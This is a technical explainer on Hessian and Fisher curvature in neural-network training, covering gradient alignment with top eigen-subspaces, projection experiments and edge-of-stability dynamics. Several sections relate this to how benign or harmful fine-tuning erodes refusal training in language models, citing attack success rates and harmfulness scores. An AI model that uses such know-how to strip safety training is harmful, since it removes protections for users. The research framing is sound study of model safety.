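# Training in a few high-curvature directions, and what it means for the safety of fine-tuned models

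## Gradients, curvature and four meanings of a small subspace

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. A small image classifier has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. A complete setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training is a path through that space. Around a trained classifier, the error on the training data rises steeply in a handful of directions and hardly changes in the others. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) reports that training steps come to lie almost entirely within the steep directions, and suggests that learning may happen there too.

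A separate body of research concerns language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training often weakens the refusals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this happens because safety, too, depends on a few steep directions, and ordinary training drifts into them. Both literatures use the term "low-dimensional subspace", but it refers to several different mathematical objects, and a result about one may be irrelevant to another.

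### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Write θ for the list of all weights. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a classifier, and for a language model that predicts the next word, it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples. The gradient g is the vector of the loss's first derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

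θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the step is short enough, the loss falls by about η times the squared length of g. Most training estimates g from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

That estimate leaves out the change of the gradient along the way. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, supplies the correction. For a change of weights Δθ,

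L(θ+Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

The middle term on the right is the slope and the last is the curvature. For a network with p weights, the Hessian has p rows and p columns, too many entries to read one by one, so researchers look at its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction v that H only scales, Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the curvature along each is independent of the rest. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector adds ½λs² to the loss, on top of the change due to the slope. A move of length 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 if λ = 20, but only 0.000005 if λ = 0.001. If λ is negative, the loss curves downwards in that direction.

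The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and it limits the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, derive the limit from a parabola with a single weight x, L(x) = ½λx² + bx + c, where λ is positive. The minimum lies at x* = −b/λ, and the gradient at x is λ(x − x*). One step of gradient descent therefore changes the distance to the minimum as follows:

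x_new − x* = (1 − ηλ)(x − x*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative with magnitude below 1, so the weight overshoots the minimum at each step but still converges. If λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges.

With many weights and a quadratic loss, each eigenvector direction behaves like a separate parabola. Cohen and colleagues give an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit 2/η is about 22, so the error shrinks in both directions. Each step multiplies it by −0.8 in the steep direction and by 0.91 in the shallow one. At 0.11, the limit is about 18, so the steep error grows, multiplied by −1.2 at each step, while the shallow error keeps shrinking. The steepest direction therefore limits the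 learning rate, and with it how fast the error can shrink in the other directions.

The loss of a real network is not a parabola, and its curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at every step and found that the sharpness tended to climb until it reached 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction once the sharpness crossed the limit, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss still went on falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. They call this regime the edge of stability. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at that value, though the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly.

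### The spectrum of a trained classifier

The Hessian's spectrum is the list of all its eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) examined the spectrum before and after training and described two parts, a bulk that reflects how many surplus weights the network has and edges that depend on the data. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) computed the full spectrum for a network with about 5,000 weights. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were far larger. Some slightly negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training, but they were orders of magnitude smaller in size than the large positive ones.

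Sagun and colleagues tested what determines the number of large eigenvalues by training networks on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points, each cluster a class. In their main experiment, the number of eigenvalues above the gap equalled the number of classes. The match was weaker in several runs with a different activation function, where counting the eigenvalues above the widest gap gave two or three whether there were 2 classes or 20. Widening the hidden layers from 10 units to 70 on the same data left the large eigenvalues mostly unchanged and added eigenvalues to the bulk.

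Gur-Ari and colleagues turned this pattern into the definitions now in use. For a task with k classes, the top subspace is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, meaning every direction that can be made by combining them. The bulk subspace contains all directions at right angles to it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they counted 10 large eigenvalues. When they relabelled the same images as even or odd, only 2 remained, so the count depends on the number of classes in the task rather than the number of different digits in the images. They also found that the steepest eigenvector has non-zero entries in every layer. A steep direction combines a great many weights and can't be found by picking out a few important ones.

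These networks were tiny, and it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in modern ones. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, approximated the spectrum of networks with tens of millions of weights and found the same pattern. A follow-up, *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), traced the large eigenvalues to structure in the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Computing the whole spectrum exactly is still impractical at full scale. The largest eigenvalues are easier to compute, because software can multiply H by any vector without writing H out, and repeating this multiplication reveals the directions of highest curvature.

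Researchers have not settled why the bulk is so flat. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which captures how the outputs respond to the weights, and a remainder, which captures the curvature of the outputs, weighted by the model's remaining errors. Sagun and colleagues argued that the remainder is small late in training and that, in a network with a single output, each training example adds only one direction to G. Such a network must then have many eigenvalues near zero if it has more weights than examples. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, replies that this argument cannot explain why the flat bulk persists when examples far outnumber weights, and that bulk and outliers also appear in regression, where there are no classes to count. Arjevani's account starts from a nearby, more symmetrical network in which many eigenvalues are equal, and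 a small departure from that symmetry splits them into the clusters that experimenters see.

Linear networks allow more definite results. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) approximate the Hessian by G and show that, if the layers are balanced, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width. They also predict that, in their setting, sharpness grows with the share of the largest class, but this prediction failed when they used raw instead of standardised inputs.

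### The Fisher information matrix

For language models, much of the safety literature replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix F. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to a response y after a prompt x. One takes the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, multiplies it by its own transpose to get a matrix, and averages over prompts and over responses that the model itself generates:

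F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains that if the weights move by a small Δθ, the model's distribution over responses shifts by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix. This shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A small move in a direction with a large Fisher eigenvalue therefore changes the outputs a lot. Unlike the Hessian, F cannot have negative eigenvalues.

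F is often close to H. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) reviews the proof that, for a model trained with cross-entropy, F equals the generalised form of G, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. F therefore differs from H only by the rest of the Hessian, which shrinks as the model's errors shrink and vanishes when the model fits its data perfectly. This makes F a good approximation of H late in training, but only when both matrices are computed from the same examples. The paper also warns against substituting the "empirical Fisher" for F, as many papers do. The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the dataset instead of the model's own responses, and in general it does not capture curvature.

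The high-curvature directions depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Springer and colleagues compute one Fisher matrix per skill, using safe answers to risky prompts for the safety matrix. They show that if the model starts out optimal at a skill, a small weight change Δθ reduces that skill by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the skill's Fisher matrix. The Hessian of a fine-tuning loss on mathematics problems is a different matrix, with its own high-curvature directions.

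### Safety training and the measures of harm

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests. According to *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), this safety training can use written examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human judgements, or direct training on pairs of better and worse answers. Users often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data to suit a specialised field, a house style or a single task. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact change to some of the matrices. Fine-tuning is called harmful if the data contains harmful content and benign if it doesn't.

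Zhang and colleagues report two measures of the damage for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The harmfulness score is the average rating, from 1 (harmless) to 5, that a judge model gives to the answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0% and 1.00. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the scores to 95.2% and 4.90, while fine-tuning on a harmless database task raised them to 15.4% and 2.45.

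Definitions vary between papers. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers use "harmful score" for the share of answers that a moderation model flags, which is closer to an attack success rate. Results also depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight common evaluators on the same 1,040 responses and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. When a single judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Under all eight evaluators, though, the stronger of two attacks had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher. Measurement choices are therefore unlikely to explain a jump from near zero to 90% within one study, but they could account for a difference of a few points between two studies.

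### Four objects with one name

Papers on training and on safety use "small subspace", "low-rank" and "low-dimensional" for at least four things:

- The top Hessian subspace, which depends on the loss, on the data and on the point θ at which one computes H.
- The span of a training run, meaning all the directions one can build from the gradients at successive steps, or from the successive changes of the weights. Computing it requires no Hessian.
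- The matrix rank of an update. A language model's weights sit mostly in large matrices, and a change ΔW to one of them has rank r if r is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it.
- The set of weight directions on which refusals depend, in which a small move changes how the model responds to harmful requests.

None of these implies another without evidence. For example, the gradient can lie almost entirely in the top subspace even though half of the weights' total movement during training lies outside it. For a loss with two weights, L = ½(20x² + y²), the gradient at the point (1, 1) is (20, 1), and 99.75% of its squared length lies along the steep axis, which is the top subspace here. But the minimum is at (0, 0), so the weights must travel as far along the shallow axis as along the steep one.

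Matrix rank differs even more from the other meanings, because it does not count dimensions of weight space. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. A change to any single entry has rank one, and sums of such changes can produce any matrix, so rank-one updates together span all 16.8 million dimensions. Conversely, a run that only adds multiples of the identity matrix moves along a single line in weight space, yet its total change has the full rank of 4,096.

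One safety paper illustrates the difference between low matrix rank and concentrated curvature. Zhang and colleagues decomposed the safety gradient (the gradient of the loss on an example of refusing a harmful request) matrix by matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest components held 92% of its squared size, so the gradient has approximately low matrix rank. To explain why safety comes back quickly under retraining, they then assume that the curvature of the loss is also concentrated in a few directions, and call this assumption consistent with their measurements. The assumption may well be true, but a gradient of low matrix rank could lie anywhere in the spectrum of the Hessian.

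Springer and colleagues are more careful to distinguish low rank in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading a prompt, from low rank in weight space. They prove that, under stated conditions, low rank in the activations carries over to the Fisher matrix. They also estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, one module at a time, and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply. But they define the directions that safety depends on as the matrix's leading eigenvectors, which exist however small the eigenvalues are, so the curvature along these directions has to be measured. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training left the Fisher geometry of safety flatter than in the baseline model.

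## The finding that gradients lie in the top subspace

Sagun and colleagues had described how the loss curves around a classifier. Gur-Ari and colleagues asked how the gradient lies relative to that curvature as training proceeds. At each point they split the gradient into g_top, its projection onto the top subspace, and g_bulk, the remainder, and computed the fraction

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

Because g_top and g_bulk are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. An f_top of 1 therefore means the gradient has no component in the bulk.

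### The measured fraction

They trained three image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST. The other two were trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. These were a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design. Each dataset has ten classes, so the top subspace had ten dimensions. The training steps used small batches, but they computed g and H from the entire training set. Their f_top therefore describes the slope of the full training loss, rather than the noisy estimate used for each step.

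In all three networks, f_top started small and rose close to 1 early in training. For the MNIST network, the 20 eigenvectors with the highest curvature held 20% of the gradient's squared length before training. After 50 steps, when the network had seen 3,200 images, they held 94%, with 93% in the first ten and 1% in the next ten. This network has about 90,000 weights, so a random direction would have only about 0.01% of its squared length in any given ten dimensions. The gradient had components along all of the first ten eigenvectors, not just one.

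### A cheaper proxy

Finding the top eigenvectors repeatedly during training is expensive. For a wider survey, Gur-Ari and colleagues used the overlap between g and Hg:

overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It lies between −1 and 1, and computing it takes a single multiplication by H. To estimate its value for a gradient in the top subspace, they took a vector w whose component along each of the k top eigenvectors is +1 or −1 at random, with nothing in the bulk. Its overlap is

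overlap(w, Hw) = Σλᵢ / √(k Σλᵢ²)

They then assumed that the top eigenvalues rise in equal steps, λᵢ ∝ i, which roughly matched what they saw with ten classes. For large k, the values of i sum to about k²/2 and their squares to about k³/3, so the overlap is √(3/4), or about 0.87. A random vector in the full weight space has a much smaller overlap, because most of its length lies in directions where the eigenvalues of H are close to zero. For the MNIST network, its overlap would be about 0.01 if the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero.

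The table gives the mean overlap over the last 1,000 steps of each run. Unless the table lists other values, the batch size was 64 and the learning rate was 0.1.

| Data | Network and variation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layers | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, smooth activation function | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, batch size 256 | 0.97 |
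| MNIST | Fully connected, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional, with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional, Adam optimiser | 0.89 |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected regression, batch size 100 | 0.99 |

The overlap was still 0.86 with random labels, which a network can only memorise, so alignment on the training data does not depend on learning anything that carries over to new images. Adam, the optimiser in the second-last row, is a common alternative to plain stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

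A high overlap is weaker evidence than a high f_top, because a gradient along any eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has an overlap of exactly 1, even if that eigenvector is in the bulk. For the loss ½(20x² + y²), the gradient at (0, 1) lies entirely along the shallow axis, and its overlap is still 1. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore also plotted f_top itself for six of the nine variations, and it rose close to 1 in each. They did not plot it for the regression task, the CIFAR10 run with random labels or the run with dropout and batch normalisation.

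How concentrated the gradient is seems to depend heavily on batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using averages over the current batch. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) compares a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR10 with and without it. Without it, the top ten eigenvectors held almost all of the gradient's squared length, reproducing the original finding. With it, the concentration was much weaker, and the largest eigenvalues stood out less from the bulk. This is hard to reconcile with the high f_top for ResNet-18, whose standard design includes batch normalisation.

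The steepest directions also matter less in some tasks other than classification. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (AliAhmad and Shukla, 2026) studies networks that learn to solve differential equations. It ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the gradient each one carries rather than by eigenvalue. In a network of 1,981 weights trained on a wave equation, using the full dataset at every step, a small set of eigenvectors held 95% of the gradient's squared length. For much of training, the set included eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as well as those with the largest. With a fixed learning rate, it shrank to the single steepest eigenvector after the loss spiked around step 5,000. The result comes from a single random seed.

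### Persistence of the top subspace

Even if the gradient lies in only ten directions at every step, training could still explore thousands of directions over a whole run if those ten kept changing. The idea that training stays in a single tiny subspace therefore depends on a second finding, that the top subspace changes slowly.

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much the top subspace changed between steps t₁ and t₂. They took each of the top k eigenvectors at t₂, computed the share of its squared length inside the top subspace at t₁, and averaged the shares. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. From about step 100 onwards, the score remained substantial even when t₂ was many times larger than t₁. But the score for the subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors fell quickly, no matter how late t₁ was.

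They also varied the number of eigenvectors from 2 to 20. For both the MNIST network and ResNet-18, the average score was roughly level up to nine dimensions, one less than the number of classes (k), and declined steadily from ten onwards. They left open whether the top subspace has k or k − 1 dimensions.

Individual eigenvectors are less stable than the subspace they span, and sometimes rotate quickly within it. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) tracked the leading eigenvector of a small fully connected network for 100,000 steps on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Under stochastic gradient descent, the eigenvector gradually stabilised. Under Adam, its earlier and later directions differed almost as much as the leading eigenvectors of two randomly initialised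 networks do. Rotation inside a fixed ten-dimensional subspace could produce the same result, so the top subspace may persist under Adam too.

The optimiser also affected how many weights a steep direction involves. Under Adam, the steepest eigenvector became concentrated on roughly ten weights, while under stochastic gradient descent it spread across the network. The earlier observation that a steep direction combines many weights may therefore not hold for networks trained with Adam.

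### A two-class model

Gur-Ari and colleagues illustrated these effects with a classifier simple enough to solve by hand. Its inputs are vectors with d entries, drawn from two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The clouds' centres, μ₁ and μ₂, are unit vectors at right angles to each other. In the simplest version, the clouds shrink to points, which leaves two distinct training examples. The classifier has no hidden layers, and its only weights are the 2d entries of two vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, one per class. Its scores for an input x are θ₁·x and θ₂·x, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

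Let a = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂. These are the margins by which the correct class outscores the wrong one on the two examples. The loss is

L = ½ log(1 + exp(−a)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−b))

The weights affect the loss only through a and b. The margin a changes along u₁ = (μ₁, −μ₁), which moves θ₁ and θ₂ in opposite directions, and b changes along u₂ = (μ₂, −μ₂). The loss is constant in the remaining 2d − 2 directions, so the gradient is always a combination of u₁ and u₂. The Hessian has rank two, with u₁ and u₂ as its eigenvectors, so f_top is 1 at every point.

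Late in training, both margins are large and the loss is close to ½exp(−a) + ½exp(−b). If the steps are small enough to treat time t as continuous, gradient descent gives

da/dt = η exp(−a), so a = log(ηt + c₁)

where c₁ is a constant set by the starting point. The margin b follows the same law with its own constant. The loss then falls as 1/(ηt), the gradient with respect to θ₁ approaches (μ₂ − μ₁)/(2ηt), and both non-zero eigenvalues approach 1/(ηt). The top subspace stays fixed while the gradient and the curvature inside it shrink.

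The authors then ran simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs and 2, 5 or 10 classes. When they gave the clouds a small width, the bulk acquired small non-zero eigenvalues, and the gradient still moved into the top subspace. When they added a bias, a constant added to each class's score, the top eigenvalues became unequal and the gradient lined up with the smallest of them. To first order, one step changes the gradient as follows:

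g_new ≈ (1 − ηH)g

With a small learning rate, the gradient therefore shrinks fastest along the steepest directions. But applied to the whole spectrum, this argument implies that the gradient should end up in the bulk, whereas the experiments found it in the top subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues reply that the gradient is zero in exactly flat directions, and that the linear approximation may fail late in training. The first reply is sound for the two-point model, where nothing outside the top subspace affects the loss. In a real network, however, the bulk is only nearly flat, so the two-point model doesn't show what happens there.

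### Later theory

The linear argument omits the noise from random batches, which displaces the weights. On a quadratic loss, a displacement of s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ produces a gradient of λs, so the same displacement produces a much larger gradient in a high-curvature direction than in a low-curvature one. Displacements from earlier batches remain in the weights, so they can raise f_top even when the gradient is measured on the full dataset.

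In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed this case mathematically. They proved that, with a constant learning rate and a starting point far from the minimum, f_top first falls and then settles at a high value that depends on the noise and the spectrum. Unless f_top is already very high, a critical learning rate separates steps that lower it on average from steps that raise it. Their quadratic has fixed curvature, and its top directions make up a constant share of all dimensions, whereas the MNIST network has ten top directions among about 90,000 dimensions. Gur-Ari and colleagues did not report an initial fall, and f_top started low in their networks.

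*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024) proved a different kind of alignment, between the weights and the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. Its first model is close to the one above, with k Gaussian clouds whose centres are linearly independent and a classifier with one weight vector per class. After a number of steps proportional to the input dimension, each weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its own block of the Hessian, with an error that is small when the clouds are narrow. This happens because the weight vectors and these eigenvectors both lie close to the span of the k cloud centres.

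Because this theorem is about the position of the weights rather than the direction of the gradient, it supports a low-dimensional account of learning more directly than f_top does, for its class of models. But the subspace is larger. It has k blocks with k directions each, which allows up to k² dimensions, or 100 for a ten-class task, compared with the ten that Gur-Ari and colleagues counted.

The second model is a two-layer network that must separate four clouds into two classes, a task that no single-layer network can solve. Alignment again occurs within each layer. If the network finds an optimal solution, four large eigenvalues separate from the bulk in the second layer during training. Sometimes training ends at a poor classifier instead, in which case fewer large eigenvalues emerge and the weights align with this smaller subspace. Alignment therefore does not show that a network has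 learned its task well.

### From gradients to learning

A small step −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². The step −ηg_top, which discards g_bulk, should lower it by about η‖g_top‖², or f_top times as much, so at an f_top of 0.93 it should keep 93% of the decrease. Because gradients lie mostly in the top subspace, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. Curvature there is positive, and they suggested that this might partly explain why gradient descent succeeds on a loss that is not convex overall. They also proposed a form of Newton's method that needs less computation because it would divide the gradient by the curvature only within the top subspace.

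Ghorbani and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concentration, arguing that a gradient concentrated in steep directions gives little guidance towards the optimum and slows training. In their ResNet without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the weights at the end of training. In the trained network, eigenvalues near zero also made up almost half of the total size of all eigenvalues, so the shallow directions mattered together.

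The short argument is also least reliable in the steep directions. With curvature included, a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about

−η‖g‖²(1 − ηλ/2)

The predicted decrease is halved when λ = 1/η and disappears when λ reaches the stability limit 2/η. The argument also assumes that the weights move along the gradient, which is not true of Adam. In experiments by Marjankowska and colleagues, the average alignment of Adam's steps with each of the top three eigenvectors stayed below 0.1.

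Gur-Ari and colleagues said their inference depended on the linear approximation, and warned that repeated g_top steps might alter the spectrum or cause the top subspace to start changing. They did not train a network with such steps, so their claim about learning remained a conjecture, and later projection experiments contradicted it.

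## Why most learning happens outside the top subspace

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained networks normally until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top subspace. When they then confined every further step to that subspace, learning stopped. When they instead removed the part of each step that lay in the top subspace, and with it most of the gradient, the networks learned as well as before.

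### The projection test

Song and colleagues ran the test on three small classifiers. A fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs each had a top subspace of ten dimensions, one for each class. A two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, learned to label 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, so its top subspace had two dimensions. Each training step used a batch of 50 examples and a small, constant learning rate.

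They measured alignment by the length fraction ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, which is the square root of the f_top that Gur-Ari and colleagues used. A length fraction of 0.95 corresponds to an f_top of about 0.90. Once a running average of the length fraction passed 0.95, they switched from ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to one of two modified rules:

θ ← θ − ηPg (top-projected SGD)

θ ← θ − η(I − P)g (bulk-projected SGD)

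Here g is the gradient on the current batch, and P, recomputed at every step, is the matrix that projects a vector onto the top subspace. The paper calls the two rules Dom-SGD and Bulk-SGD.

In all three networks, the loss stopped falling under top-projected SGD, and over a long run it rose slowly. Under bulk-projected SGD, it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD. The linear argument predicts nearly the reverse, with top-projected SGD keeping about 90% of the decrease in loss at each step and bulk-projected SGD about 10%.

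The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the Transformer about 69% of its sentences. Top-projected SGD also stalled with cross-entropy instead of the squared-error loss used in the main runs, and on VGG11 and ResNet8, two standard image classifiers. On the full MNIST dataset, bulk-projected SGD matched ordinary SGD on test images too, while top-projected SGD brought no improvement.

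The distance the weights moved gives a first hint of the reason. Under top-projected SGD, the weights soon stopped moving away from the point of the switch because the steps, though nearly as long as before, cancelled one another. Under ordinary and bulk-projected SGD, the weights moved away much faster, and at similar rates.

### Batch noise in a steep valley

Song and colleagues traced the alignment to the random choice of batches. When they switched from batches to the full dataset at step 20,000 of a run on MNIST, the length fraction dropped to nearly 0 almost at once, while the loss and the top eigenvalues continued smoothly. The fraction jumped to nearly 1 when they switched from the full dataset to batches. Smaller batches strengthened the alignment, as did adding artificial noise to full-batch descent.

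Yet the noise hardly changed the path of training. With the same starting point and learning rate, runs with batches and with the full dataset stayed close together relative to the distance each travelled. Two networks can therefore follow almost the same path and learn equally well even when one has its gradient in the top subspace and the other has it in the bulk.

A loss with two weights reproduces all of this:

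L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The Hessian of L has eigenvalues 1000 and 1, and the x-axis is the top subspace. Each training step used either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, picked at random to imitate batches. These two losses average to L. Training started at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.0001, far below the stability limit of 2/1000.

Full-batch descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. After 100 steps, x is about 0.00003 and y is still 0.99, so the gradient points almost entirely along y. With random batches, a step instead gives

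x_new = 0.9x ± 0.01y

The random term keeps pushing x away from zero. These pushes balance the shrinkage when the typical size of x is about 0.023 times y, or 0.011 when y is 0.5.

The point (0.01, 0.5) is therefore typical. The gradient there is (1000x, y) = (10, 0.5), and about 99.9% of its length lies along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss, while y accounts for 0.125. Setting x to 0 would still leave 71% of the loss.

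Noisy steps can't make that correction either. Without noise, one step would move x from 0.01 to 0.009 and lower the loss by 0.0095. The noise also pushes x by ±0.005, which adds 0.0125 to the loss on average, so the expected loss rises by 0.003. The same step lowers the loss along y by only 0.000025, but thousands of later steps continue in the same direction, and the learning comes from the sum of these small decreases.

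Song and colleagues describe the loss around a real network as a valley. The top subspace runs up the steep walls, and the floor slopes gently downwards along some direction in the bulk. Batch noise keeps the weights slightly up one wall or the other, where the gradient points mostly across the valley. Top-projected SGD only moves from wall to wall, while bulk-projected SGD moves along the valley but doesn't correct its position on the wall. The inference from a large f_top fails because f_top predicts only the decrease in loss from one small, noiseless step, not how much of the loss lies in the steep directions or how long the decrease can continue.

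Deng and colleagues worked out when a projected step raises the loss, for any quadratic. Along a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let G be the component of the full gradient and κ² the variance of the batch noise in that component. Their condition then says that a step along this eigenvector lowers the expected loss only if

η < (2/λ) × G²/(G² + κ²)

Without noise, this limit is the usual 2/λ, and noise lowers it. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the limit is about 0.00008 for x and 0.4 for y. At any learning rate between those two limits, including the example's 0.0001, a top-projected step raises the expected loss and a bulk-projected step lowers it.

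Such a range of learning rates exists as long as f_top is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap between the top and bulk eigenvalues widens. The critical value also depends on the loss, and near the minimum the order of the two limits can reverse. The theory therefore explains stalling in networks that are still learning, like those in the projection test, but may not explain it in networks that have almost converged.

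The same analysis predicts how strong the alignment becomes. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, f_top settles near

(sum of the top eigenvalues) / (sum of all eigenvalues)

A few very large eigenvalues are then enough to put most of the gradient in the top subspace, whatever the network is learning. In practice, the noise also tends to be stronger along high-curvature directions, which puts even more of the gradient there.

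Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, observed the noise more directly. In Local SGD, several machines start from the same weights, train separately for a few steps and then average their weights. The copies drift apart because they see different batches. With four machines and five steps between averages, the recent differences between the copies spanned a subspace that contained a substantial part of the gradient's top component. They computed this subspace without using the Hessian.

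The projection test was also repeated on the averaged step instead of on each gradient. On a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, training with only the top component stalled, while training with only the bulk component closely followed normal training.

### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Full-batch descent has no batch noise, and at a small learning rate its gradient lies mostly in the bulk. At a large learning rate, the gradient again aligns with the top subspace. Song and colleagues trained the fully connected network on the full set of 5,000 digits with η = 0.1, so the stability limit 2/η was 20. As the sharpness reached 20, the fraction of the gradient's length in the top subspace rose sharply and stayed near 1. When they switched to projected steps at step 2,500, top-projected descent again stalled, while bulk-projected descent worked as well as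 the original.

This time the cause is overshooting. Near the limit, each step carries the weights across the valley to a similar height on the opposite wall. Because the walls are steep, even a small oscillation can dominate the gradient. Successive steps cancel, as they do with batch noise, but they alternate regularly.

On a pure quadratic, the oscillation would grow without limit as soon as the sharpness passed 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained why real networks usually escape this, and called the mechanism self-stabilisation. Suppose that x measures the displacement across the valley and that the curvature s depends on another weight, z:

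L = ½s(z)x²

The gradient with respect to z is ½s′(z)x², so it is negligible while x is small. As the oscillation in x grows, this gradient pushes z towards lower curvature. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again. Meanwhile, the overall loss falls through movement at right angles to the oscillation.

Through this mechanism, the steep component helps reduce the curvature, even though it does not lower the loss directly. Bulk-projected descent takes no steps along x, so the oscillation that would push the curvature down cannot build up. In the experiment, the sharpness rose above 2/η, as expected. Similarly, with small batches and a small learning rate, top-projected SGD reduced the sharpness, while bulk-projected SGD increased it faster than ordinary SGD did.

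Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient slightly uphill of the current weights to find flatter solutions. It has its own edge of stability, where its steps also moved into the top subspace. Projecting the steps onto that subspace again stopped progress.

### Separate learning rates for steep and flat directions

Momentum and Adam do not step along the current gradient, so its direction is an even poorer guide to how the weights move. On MNIST, the length fraction of the actual steps was between 0.5 and 0.8 with momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 with Adam. Training still stalled when Song and colleagues projected the steps of either method onto the top subspace.

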